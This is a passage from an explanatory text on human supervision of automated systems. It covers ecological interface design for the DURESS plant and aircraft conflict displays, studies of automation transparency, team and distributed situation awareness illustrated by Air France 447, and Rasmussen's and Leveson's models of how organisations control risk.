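At Three Mile Island, such a display would have most prominently shown the loss of water and the two available responses, which were closing the backup valve and keeping the emergency supply running. Next to the relief valve, it would have shown both the command and the evidence of what the valve had done. Vicente and Rasmussen use this arrangement in a simulated water system, where a blocked valve is easy to spot because it is set to open but the measured flow through it is zero. The same comparison would reveal a valve that has been commanded to close but is still letting water through.

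The order should change only when two sensors disagree, because the calculated options may then be wrong and the disagreement is the most useful thing to show. A ship's display, for example, should stop drawing a safe course and show both positions, so that the officer can look out of the window and work out which one to believe.

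## How are displays of possible actions built, and do they work?

Before drawing a display of possible actions, an ecological interface designer has to work out what the operator can do and what each action affects. Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated the method on DURESS, a simulated water-heating plant that Vicente built for experiments.

DURESS has two tanks. The operator has to keep one at 40°C and the other at 20°C, while supplying as much water from each as outside users demand. Two streams of water can each feed either tank. The operator adjusts six valves, two pumps and two heaters, and sees the effects only after a delay. Heating a tank while it is empty damages it, and so does letting it overflow.

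### From purpose to physical form

Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, analysed such systems with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical form.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Water at 40°C and 20°C, in the amounts demanded |
| Abstract function | The laws and balances that govern it | Conservation of mass and energy in each tank |
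| Generalised function | The general processes involved | Adding, storing, removing and heating water |
| Physical function | The components and their settings | Valves, pumps, heaters and tanks |
| Physical form | Where things are and what they look like | The layout of the pipes and tanks |

The designer looks one level up to find out why something is there and one level down to find out how it is done. For example, a heater supplies heat, the heat maintains the energy in the tank, and the energy keeps the water at 40°C.

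The links between levels also reveal side effects. The temperature of the water depends on how much energy each kilogram holds, so the temperature goal depends on both the energy and the amount of water. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres at 40°C and the operator adds 10 litres at 10°C to keep up with demand. The temperature falls to

(100 × 40 + 10 × 10) / 110 ≈ 37.3°C

An operator thinking only about the water supply has just created a temperature problem. No change to the plant would prevent this, because it follows from what temperature is. Other side effects come from the plant's layout. Because the tanks share two streams, sending more water to one tank can reduce the flow to the other. Giving each tank its own stream would solve that, but a blocked pump would then cut off a tank. With shared streams, the operator can still supply both tanks from the remaining stream.

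A conventional plant diagram shows the goals, the components and how the pipes connect them. It leaves out the two levels between the goals and the components, where the operator has to reason about flows and balances.

### Turning the physics into shapes

The designer then looks for shapes that behave like the physics. For the water in a tank,

rate of change of volume = (mass flowing in − mass flowing out) / density

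The DURESS display draws the inflow as a bar across the top of a figure and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, and joins their ends with a line. The line is vertical when the two flows are equal. When the outflow is larger, the line slopes outwards towards the bottom, and the operator can see that the level should be falling. A similar figure shows the energy. Between the two figures, a diagonal line converts the energy in the tank into a temperature, and its tilt changes with the volume.

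Suppose the first tank's temperature drifts from 40°C. If the diagonal has tilted, the amount of water has changed, and the operator should look at the water balance. If it hasn't, the problem is in the energy balance, where the operator can compare the energy going in with the energy coming out. The bar for incoming energy has two shades, one for the heater and one for the heat that arrives with the water. The operator can trace a missed goal to a likely cause in a few glances, without reading every valve.

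Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour that a display has to support. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little thought, such as steering. Rule-based behaviour applies a known response to a familiar cue, and knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of the system when no known response fits. The funnel can support all three. An operator who drags a valve's marker with the mouse and watches the line straighten is using a skill. One who has learned to turn down the heater when the tank is nearly empty is following a rule. If the level falls while the line stays vertical, no rule may apply, and the operator has to reason that water is leaving somewhere the flow meters don't cover.

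The DURESS display shows operators the energy balance but doesn't let them set it directly, so they have to adjust heaters and valves one at a time. Vicente and Rasmussen suggested automatic controllers that would accept a command at any level, but thought they would be hard to build because one component often serves several functions.

### Two aircraft on a collision course

Mulder and colleagues applied the method to pilots who would have to keep clear of other aircraft without a controller's help. The physics of a water tank is well known, but flight textbooks describe how one aircraft moves and contain little about what governs the distance between two. The team needed several years of simulations and revisions to settle on a hierarchy built around relative motion. They began with safety as the only purpose, then added productivity and efficiency after finding manoeuvres that were safe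 but sent the aircraft back the way it had come.

Suppose a pilot is flying north at 480 knots. Another aircraft, 30 nautical miles east and 30 north of the pilot, is flying west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in 30/480 of an hour, or 3.75 minutes. The rules require them to stay at least 5 miles apart.

What matters is how the pilot's aircraft moves relative to the other one. Subtracting the other aircraft's velocity from its own gives a relative motion to the north-east, directly at the other aircraft. The two are √(30² + 30²) ≈ 42.4 miles apart, so to miss by 5 miles, the relative motion has to point away from the line between them by at least

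arcsin(5 / 42.4) ≈ 6.8°

Because both aircraft fly at the same speed, a turn changes the direction of relative motion by half the angle of the turn. The pilot therefore has to turn by at least 13.5°. If she keeps her heading, she has to slow to 480 × tan(45° − 6.8°), or about 378 knots, and her aircraft may not be able to fly that slowly.

| Manoeuvre | Smallest change that works | Where she passes |
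|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 13.5° | Behind the other aircraft |
| Turn left | 13.5° | In front |
| Slow down | To 378 knots | Behind |
| Speed up | To 609 knots, too fast for an airliner | In front |
| Turn right and slow down | About 7°, and to 420 knots | Behind |

These figures assume that the other aircraft keeps its course and speed and that the pilot acts at once. If she waited two minutes, the aircraft would be less than 20 miles apart, and she would need to turn by about 29° or slow to about 281 knots.

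### How a solution-space display draws the conflict

A solution-space display shows all of these options in one picture. An arrow shows the aircraft's heading by its direction and the aircraft's speed by its length. Two semicircles mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. The display omits turns of more than 90° because they would take the aircraft away from its destination.

The display then adds a triangular zone for the other aircraft. If the tip of the pilot's arrow lies inside the zone, the two aircraft will pass less than 5 miles apart. In the example, the point of the triangle is at the other aircraft's velocity, 480 knots west. From there the zone opens to the north-east, 6.8° either side of its centre line, and the tip of the pilot's arrow lies exactly on that line. To resolve the conflict, she changes her heading or speed until the tip is outside the zone. The zone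 widens as the aircraft approach each other, so she can also see that waiting would leave her fewer headings and speeds to choose from.

Earlier displays used separate bands for forbidden headings and forbidden speeds. Each band assumes that the pilot changes nothing else. In the example, the heading band would cover 13.5° to either side, and the speed band would run from 378 to 609 knots. A computer might sensibly advise turning right by 7° and slowing to 420 knots, the smallest overall change to the arrow, but both values would fall inside the forbidden bands. Mulder and colleagues say such advice confused pilots and made them less confident in the system. The solution-space display shows the recommended arrow plainly outside the zone.

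Each additional aircraft adds a zone, and the remaining space shows what the pilot can safely do. The Battenberg course indicator of 1892, which helped ships manoeuvre around each other, was a precursor of this idea.

According to *Solution space path planning* (2026), the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, introduced a related display for its air traffic controllers in 2024. Mulder and colleagues cited an analysis in which controllers' responses to earlier alerts caused nearly half of all short-term conflict alerts. A controller who can see the remaining safe options should be less likely to create a new conflict while solving another. The team expected the display to cut such alerts to a minimum but gave no trial results to support this.

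### Do people do better with these displays?

Vicente and his students ran the first tests on DURESS. One, published by Pawlak and Vicente in 1996, compared the ecological display with a plant diagram showing only the components and goals. People practised daily for four weeks with one display or the other. The two groups performed equally well in normal operation, but people with the ecological display detected unfamiliar faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. One weakness of the display was that it showed the plant's present state but not how the plant had got there.

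In a longer study, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six people run the plant almost daily for six months. Those with the ecological display controlled the plant more consistently but didn't necessarily understand it. People who thought about what the shapes on the display meant could come to understand the plant well, while those who merely reacted to the shapes could end up with shallow knowledge. Only three people used each display, so individual differences could easily account for much of the result.

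Another limitation of these experiments is that the ecological display added information about flows and balances that the plant diagram left out, so the better diagnoses could have come from the extra information, the shapes or both. A control group given the same information in plain numbers would have shown whether the shapes themselves helped. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that designers should decide a display's content by analysis and use experiments only to find the best form for it, but designers can overlook things in their analysis.

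Results with professionals are more mixed. In 2008 Catherine Burns and colleagues published a test with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. It compared ecological displays with traditional ones and with newer displays designed around users' needs. The ecological displays improved operators' situation awareness in scenarios for which the plant had no written procedure, mainly while the operators were still detecting the problem. They gave no consistent advantage when procedures were available. This fits the method's purpose, which is to help with events nobody planned for. However, awareness scores predict performance only moderately, so the gain may not mean that operators would handle such events better.

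In a more favourable nuclear study, Anokhin and colleagues found that an ecological display reduced errors, reaction times and operators' load, according to *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*.

Greg Jamieson tested professional petrochemical operators on a simulated process. They did better with an ecological display than with their existing displays when the ecological display also included information from an analysis of their tasks. This supports combining an analysis of the system with knowledge of the operators' work.

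The clearest negative result comes from anaesthesia. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment in which participants did worse with an ecological display than a control group did with an ordinary patient monitor. Everyone in the control group identified a case of blood loss, but three people with the ecological display didn't. Eye tracking showed that eight participants relied on the ecological display and ignored the ordinary monitor, which they knew well and could still see. The designers, Jungk and colleagues, then interviewed anaesthetists and rearranged the display around the elements that participants had looked at most.

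Aviation has many designs for these displays but less direct evidence about supervisors. *Ecological design of augmentation improves helicopter ship landing maneuvers* reports that visual aids designed this way helped people land a helicopter on a ship in a virtual environment. A pilot flying by hand is already in the loop, so this result is weak evidence about someone who has spent two hours watching an autopilot. The adoption at Maastricht shows that controllers can work with a solution-space display, but not how well they perform with it.

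*Integrated System Design* lists further controlled experiments in fields including neonatal intensive care, network management and military command, and concludes that displays built with the method can lead to better performance than existing ones. The individual results, however, suggest that people gain most when something unfamiliar happens and they have no procedure to follow, and that they may gain nothing in routine work. A buyer who tests a new display only in normal operation could therefore reject a useful one.

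### What the displays cost

Someone has to understand the system well enough to analyse it. Mulder and colleagues call the method difficult, sometimes tedious and prone to failure. There is no set procedure for turning a finished hierarchy into a picture, so designers usually need several rounds of drawing and testing.

Design work also doesn't transfer easily between tasks. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) point out that pilots plan over very different spans of time. A display for avoiding a mountain has to allow for the seconds an aircraft needs to start climbing, while one for planning an arrival an hour ahead can ignore those seconds but may have to account for fuel. Most designs cover a single span, and by 2018 nobody had built a display that integrated them all. Because regulators and training programmes standardise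 cockpit instruments, a new display has to start as an addition to the existing ones, which gives the pilot more to look at.

Faulty sensors are a more serious problem. In DURESS, a wrong volume reading would distort both the water figure and the diagonal line used to work out the temperature. The operator might notice, because the level would be changing while the inflow and outflow looked equal. But if the plant had no outflow meter and the display calculated outflow from the inflow and the change in volume, the flows would always match the change in volume. A leak would look like ordinary demand, and a wrong volume reading would produce a false but believable outflow. The Royal Majesty's autopilot failed to detect the bad GPS positions for a similar reason. After an experiment with a simulated pasteurising plant, Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson warned in 2004 that having only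 minimal sensors may make it harder to diagnose faults with an ecological display. A company that buys the display may therefore have to buy more sensors too.

People may also use up the safety margin once they can see exactly where it ends. In the conflict example, a pilot who turns by 13.5° will pass exactly 5 miles from the other aircraft if its reported position is right. If the position is wrong by 2 miles in the unfavourable direction, she will pass 3 miles away. Without a display, a cautious pilot might well turn by 20° because she couldn't tell whether a smaller turn would be enough. She would then pass about 7.4 miles away, or 5.4 miles with the same error.

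Jan Comans and colleagues at Delft have studied this concern in displays for avoiding terrain. They proposed drawing limits set by rules, such as a minimum height above the ground, alongside the physical limits. A pilot can then see that she is using up a margin while the aircraft can still clear the mountain. The same remedy would work for air traffic, by drawing a wider outer zone that allows for errors in the reported positions.

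### Showing the automation's reasoning instead

Ecological displays show the situation that both the person and the automation have to deal with. A rival approach, automation transparency, shows what the automation is doing, what it plans to do and why. If a computer advises the pilot in the example to turn left, a transparent system might add that left is the shorter detour. The solution-space display lets her check that turning left avoids the other aircraft, even if she doesn't know why the computer recommended it.

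Confusingly, engineers in some other fields call a system "transparent" when its users don't notice it, as when a phone switches between masts during a call. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call this "seeing through" the automation, as opposed to "seeing into" it. They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can go wrong when designers hide the automation.

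The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and their transition training. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS when the angle was not too steep. The crews fought an automatic system they could not see or understand, and both aircraft crashed, killing everyone aboard. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure. According to meeting notes, staff worried that presenting MCAS as new might mean more certification and training.

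Skraaning and colleagues think that a view into MCAS could have helped the pilots tremendously. That is likely, although it can't be tested, and the crews were already dealing with several other warnings. A display of the aircraft's safe flight path would have helped less, because the pilots could see that the nose was going down but didn't know what was pushing it.

Hidden automation can also be the right choice. Electronic stability control in cars automatically brakes individual wheels during a skid, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. It acts within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a driver to usefully intervene. Hiding automation is dangerous when designers wrongly assume that nobody will have to intervene.

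### Does transparency work?

Experiments on transparency have produced mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In two, crews benefited from seeing what many small automatic devices around the plant were doing, such as controllers and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). In the other, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own dedicated displays, and the benefits disappeared.

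Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle from components to automated agents that run a whole task. But that experiment seems to have changed the display as well as the automation. Information about a controller is useful next to the valve it controls, where the operator is already looking, while a separate display for an agent draws attention away from the plant. In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment from the same research programme as evidence that too much insight into automation can overload operators and distract them from their main work. The problem may therefore have been where the information was placed or how much of it there was, rather than the kind of automation.

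Much other research uses a model by Jessie Chen and colleagues that mirrors Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The automation shows its current goals and actions at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and its predicted outcome at the third. When Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this model, they found some improvements in performance and trust. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and few studies reported any effects on situation awareness. Teams had also interpreted the three levels differently, sometimes inconsistently within a single display, so a disappointing result might mean that the principle is wrong or only that the designers applied it badly.

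van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments. They saw an overall trend towards better awareness and performance, without added workload, when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. The effects varied with the task, the type of automation and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display.

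The same group later tested transparency with 34 ships' navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues. The navigators had to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. Supervising a system involves more than interpreting what it shows, though, and a navigator who understands its plan may still be slow to take over when the plan fails.

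An explanation of the automation's reasoning can't show what that reasoning leaves out, such as terrain. A display of the situation could show the terrain if its designer included it, but it wouldn't show the pilot that the autopilot is about to change mode. Supervisors need to know both what is possible and what the automation will do.

Supervisors may not need to see an automated system's reasoning all the time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an automated controller that plans aircraft routes and prepares instructions for a person to review. Its proposed working display shows the planned routes, where each instruction will take effect and any conflicts, but shows the reasons only when the human controller asks for them. The controller can check from the routes alone whether two aircraft will stay far enough apart, but would need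 the reasons to judge whether Mallard will still make a sensible choice if a thunderstorm closes a route.

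## Who is aware of the situation when many people and machines share the work?

An airliner has at least two pilots and many computers, and each has information that the others lack. A display informs only the people who look at it. Researchers disagree about what it means for such a group to be aware of its situation. Some think only the people can be aware, while others think awareness belongs to the people and machines together.

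### Awareness in each member's head

Mica Endsley defines a team's situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. If one pilot knows that the aircraft is low on fuel but the pilot planning the route doesn't, the team's awareness is deficient.

Team members need some of the same information, and Endsley uses "shared situation awareness" for how well they agree on it. For example, both pilots need to know the altitude at which the autopilot will level off, so they have to agree on it. The next radio frequency may matter only to the pilot handling the radio.

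The team's shared understanding also has to be correct. The Royal Majesty's officers agreed about where the ship was, but they were all wrong. Such agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement, because officers who disagree have a reason to check the ship's position.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The other view grew out of work by Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), he treated the whole cockpit as the system that remembers and followed one small task through it.

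An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. To slow down for landing, the crew extends slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing so that it still produces enough lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the pilot who isn't flying prepares these speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing:

1. The pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a panel and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15° and 128 for landing with the flaps at 40°.
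2. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud.
3. Both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of their own airspeed indicators.

As the aircraft slows, the pilot flying watches the airspeed needle approach a bug and calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. Neither has to recall the number 177. On the final approach, an orange bug marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so a pilot can see whether the speed is within five knots of the target without subtracting. The engineers chose that width to make the bug easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale, and hadn't intended it to be used this way.

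Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, because they don't improve the pilots' memories. The pilots now judge whether a needle is near a marker, which is a different mental task from recalling a number. The cockpit's memory consists of the cards, bugs, spoken words and pilots together, so a complete theory of one pilot's memory would not explain it.

His account is a simplified description based on an airline's procedures and more than 100 flights he observed. It explains convincingly how the work gets done, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails. The cockpit also has fewer independent checks than it seems to. If a pilot picks the wrong card, the spoken speeds and both sets of bugs will match it, and all of them will be wrong. The pilots can catch this by comparing the weight on the card with the weight on the panel only a few inches above it.

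### Different parts that fit together

The human factors researcher Neville Stanton and his colleagues extended this approach from memory to awareness. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) defines distributed situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". The knowledge may be in a person's head or in a device.

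In one example, a fire crew's handheld gas analyser shows that toxic gas has passed a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to get out. The incident commander sees him pause in a doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The analyser registers the gas level, the firefighter knows he is in danger and the commander knows that the plan has to change. These parts are different but compatible, meaning that they fit together well enough to produce the right response.

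Stanton and his co-workers call this exchange of information a transaction. The receiver combines the information with what he or she already knows, and may understand it differently from the sender. For example, the pilot flying may take an airspeed of 135 knots as a cue to reduce thrust, while the other pilot may take it as a cue to call out that the aircraft is seven knots fast.

People who share work don't always need to tell each other more. Stanton and colleagues warn that extra communication can reduce awareness by adding tasks, delaying action and drawing attention to the wrong things. They think it is more useful for people to know who is likely to have a piece of information and when to ask for it.

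### Drawing who needs what, and when

To apply the idea, Stanton and colleagues studied a simulated operations room for a Type 23 frigate at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy training school. They listened to radio exchanges while the crew dealt with threats from aircraft, ships and submarines, and interviewed an expert about the decisions involved. They then took the important nouns from the expert's answers, such as "platform" (the ship), "weapons" and "threat", and linked them with simple relations. For example, they drew "the platform has weapons" as two points joined by a line.

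The full network had 64 points, of which 12 had at least five links. The team then marked which points the crew needed in each of seven phases of the work. The crew needed five of the 12 to identify targets and ten to engage them. "Intelligence" was important only in planning. A designer could use a network like this to decide what to show on a screen during an attack and what to leave off.

The team built the frigate network to represent the knowledge the system should ideally contain for the mission. It doesn't show that any particular crew had that knowledge or fought better because of it. The team suspected that workload rises with the number of active points, but had not tested this.

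Some experimental evidence suggests that the pattern of communication links in a team affects its performance. In 1951 Harold Leavitt had groups of five people solve simple problems by passing notes, and controlled who could write to whom. Groups arranged in a circle, with nobody at the centre, made the most errors, although their members enjoyed the work more. In the 2013 paper *Y is best*, Linda Sorensen and Stanton studied communication structures and distributed awareness. In a Y-shaped team of five, one person is linked to three others, and one of those three relays messages to and from the fifth. Teams with this structure did best, and teams with better distributed awareness tended to do better at the task.

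Experimenters choose who may communicate with whom, so they can reasonably attribute differences in performance to the communication structure. The link between awareness and performance is only a correlation, and a team may exchange the right information because the task is already going well. Laboratory results are also weak evidence about which structure would suit a cockpit. A Y-shaped network depends heavily on the person in the middle, who may be the first to become overloaded in an emergency.

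### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris. Less than four hours later it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The flight recorders lay on the seabed for 23 months before France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight in its 2012 final report.

At about 2:02 am UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest while the less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying. He had not formally said which co-pilot would stand in for him, and he left no instructions for crossing the band of storms ahead.

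At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the measured speeds no longer agreed, the computers also changed the control law, the rules for converting stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. They switched from normal law to alternate law, which removed the protection that keeps the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

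The left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. Pilots have a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings, which relies on holding a suitable pitch and thrust, but neither co-pilot called for it.

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft began to roll, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up while trying to level the wings. The BEA could explain the first pull by surprise and a small drop in displayed altitude, but could only suggest possible reasons why he kept pulling. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

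At 2:10:51 a stall warning began, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. Its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, rose above 40°, and the pilots could recover only by lowering the nose.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning depended on the measured angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the right action, but when the pilot flying later did so, the measurements became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, which was wrong, and the warning stopped.

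None of the three pilots mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

### Why the crew didn't recognise the stall

The BEA couldn't establish whether the co-pilots had failed to notice the stall warning or had noticed it and not believed it. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning, so they may not have picked out the new one. The stall warning was also only a sound, because the display of minimum speeds had disappeared.

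The crew also had reasons to disbelieve the stall warning. It had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem spurious. In similar incidents, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The cockpit's message screen had shown a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots sometimes mistake the shaking of a stall for a sign of excessive speed. At one point he said, "I have the impression we have speed," and cut the thrust. The flight director's steering bars had also disappeared and then returned in a mode that indicated a climb.

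The remedy depends on which of Endsley's levels of awareness the pilots failed to reach. A visual signal might have helped if they didn't perceive the warning, but if they heard it and didn't understand that it was genuine, they needed better evidence and training. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. No instrument showed them the angle of attack. The BEA thought that displaying it, together with the aircraft's energy and limits, would probably have helped pilots make sense of the warning.

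### Did the crew lose awareness, or did the system?

The recordings support describing the crew as having lost situation awareness, since the pilots told the captain that they had lost control and didn't understand why. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue that it was the system of crew, cockpit and aircraft that lost awareness, and that investigators should ask why the necessary information didn't reach the people who needed it.

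They drew a network for each of three phases: until the autopilot disconnected, from then until the captain returned, and from his return to the crash. They took the points from the BEA's analysis and the cockpit voice recording. For example, where the BEA wrote that the pilot's briefing covered turbulence, they linked "briefing" to "turbulence". They also listed what was missing, including the flying pilot's nose-up inputs, the nearness of the aircraft's limits and the change of control law, because the BEA had written that the pilot not flying was not necessarily aware of them.

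From the networks they identified four ways for a transaction to fail:

| Type of failure | What happened on Air France 447 |
|---|---|
| Absent | No message told the pilots that the probes had iced up or why the autopilot had disconnected |
| Inappropriate | The probes sent wrong airspeeds to the aircraft's computers |
| Incomplete | The co-pilots didn't give the returning captain the full sequence of events |
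| Misunderstood | The pilots received a stall warning but didn't act on it as one |

The clearest example is the missing message about inconsistent airspeeds. The computers had detected the inconsistency and changed the control law because of it, but the message screen showed only the consequences. The pilots had to work backwards from a stream of messages to the fault.

Only the pilot flying knew what he was doing with the stick, because one pilot can't easily see the other's inputs on an A330, especially at night. According to Salmon and colleagues, he told the captain at 2:13:40, more than three and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected and 48 seconds before the crash, that he had been holding the stick back the whole time.

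The analysis re-arranges the BEA's findings, so it can't provide independent evidence for them. A third analyst, working separately, agreed with the two who produced the first networks on 91% of the points present but only 75% of the missing ones. Most of the argument depends on the missing points, which are based on what investigators, knowing the outcome, thought the pilots should have known.

Salmon and colleagues also exaggerate their disagreement with the investigators. The BEA did list the crew's failure to diagnose the stall among the events that caused the crash. But it attributed those events to training, the design of the warnings, the lack of a clear message about airspeed and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It concluded that this combination of design and training doesn't reliably make crews behave as designers expect. An investigator can reach that conclusion without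 saying that a system is aware of anything.

### Can an instrument be aware?

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley wrote, "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." On her view, a report or a display contains data, and awareness begins when a person takes the data in.

Part of this disagreement is about what "awareness" means. Stanton and colleagues say that a device has awareness at least in the sense that it holds information relevant to the situation, and Endsley wouldn't deny that a gas analyser does that. Others who study people and machines as joint systems add that people have always used tools to think, so it is arbitrary to count only what happens in the head. Hutchins's cockpit study gives this view some support, since the pilots' mental task depends on where the speed bugs are set.

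But the word can mislead a designer. A good co-pilot who sees that a colleague has misunderstood something will usually rephrase it. The A330's computers could not check whether the pilots had understood that the airspeeds were unreliable. Stanton and colleagues propose that one member of a system can compensate when another's awareness declines, but a device can do this only in ways that somebody has designed in advance.

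Endsley's complaint that critics misread her model is fair with regard to shared awareness. Stanton and colleagues write that shared awareness implies shared requirements and purposes, but under her definition, people need to agree only where their requirements overlap. The paper *Is situation awareness all in the mind* describes the psychological approach as adding up the awareness of individuals, but this description omits whether their understandings of the situation agree.

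Salmon and colleagues, from the distributed school, reply that her account still wrongly starts with each member's thoughts. They would instead study the links between the members of a system, arguing that researchers can observe what people and devices pass to each other but cannot see inside anyone's head.

Investigators can identify an absent transaction without judging what the pilots understood, because they can establish that the screen displayed no message about airspeed. But to say that the pilots misunderstood the stall warning, an analyst has to judge what they made of it, and the BEA couldn't establish even whether they had noticed it. Analysts who use the distributed account therefore still have to ask what individuals perceived and understood, although the account is better at directing attention to what those individuals were never told.

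### What designers would do differently

Designers from either school would give the A330's pilots a plain message that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The designers would differ more in how they looked for the next problem.

Following Endsley, a designer lists what each person needs to know and where those needs overlap. For example, both pilots of an aircraft need to know how close it is to a stall, so both displays should show this the same way. To test the design, an experimenter could freeze a simulator and ask each pilot separately whether the aircraft was about to stall. If only one answered correctly, the display or the training would need more work.

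A designer using the distributed account traces each piece of information from its source to whoever needs it. Salmon and colleagues suggest that pilots should tell each other about their control inputs and that the sidesticks should also convey them, so that the information gets through if either route fails. To test the system, the designer would introduce a fault and follow it through. This could reveal problems between machines that a list of people's needs might miss, such as the GPS status code that the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not use.

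The accounts also differ on common displays. CNA, a US defence research organisation, describes a belief that electronic networks would quickly give military staffs a shared picture, speed up their decisions and let scattered staffs work as well as people in one place. Endsley's definition supports a common picture for information that several people need. According to the distributed account, sending everybody everything can slow them down. These views are compatible as long as designers remember that shared awareness covers only the information people need in common.

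The sharper difference is over how much people can leave to machines. For Salmon and colleagues, it doesn't matter whether a person or a device holds a piece of information, as long as it reaches the right place at the right time. This is reasonable while the device works, as when an A330 pilot in normal law leaves stall protection to the computers. On Air France 447, the computers stopped providing that protection at 2:10:05, and two surprised pilots had to prevent a stall themselves, which they had hardly practised, without an instrument showing the angle of attack.

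Supervisors therefore need more awareness than their routine work requires. A designer can let the computers hold the information about a stall during normal flight, but should also decide how the pilots will learn that stall protection has been lost, and give them enough practice and information to fly without it.

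## Why do organisations fail to act when their parts understand a system differently?

Aircraft pilots and power grid operators depend on designers, maintenance crews, managers and regulators whom they may never meet. Everyone involved has a mental model of the same system, but nobody's model covers all of it. Together they can know enough to prevent an accident without any of them acting.

### Each level works from its own picture

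Jens Rasmussen, who devised the abstraction hierarchy for describing a plant, also described the hierarchy of people who control one. In a 1997 paper he put government and regulators at the top, then the company, its managers and its operators, with the physical process at the bottom. In simplified form:

| Level | What people there decide | How they learn about the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The rules, and which designs to approve | Applications, inspections, accident reports |
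| Company | Budgets, equipment, staffing | Audits, performance figures |
| Management | Procedures, schedules, training | Shift reports, complaints |
| Operators | How to run the process | Instruments, alarms, phone calls |

Rasmussen worried that people at each level make sensible decisions about their own part of the system, usually under pressure to save money or effort, without seeing how the decisions combine. One of his examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had designed the ship, planned the harbour, loaded the cargo and drawn up the timetable, and none of them could easily see the danger their choices created together.

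Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats each pair of neighbouring levels as a control loop. In a simple control loop, a thermostat compares the measured temperature with the setting and turns the heating on or off. If someone hangs it next to a hot lamp, it will leave the room cold even though it is working as designed. Managers similarly compare reports from below with what they want and send down new instructions, which will be wrong if the reports mislead them.

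Leveson calls a controller's understanding of the system it controls a process model. The model covers how the system behaves and its current state. A human controller's process model combines a mental model with the person's current awareness. The controller needs feedback to keep the model up to date, but feedback can arrive late, lose important details on the way or never arrive.

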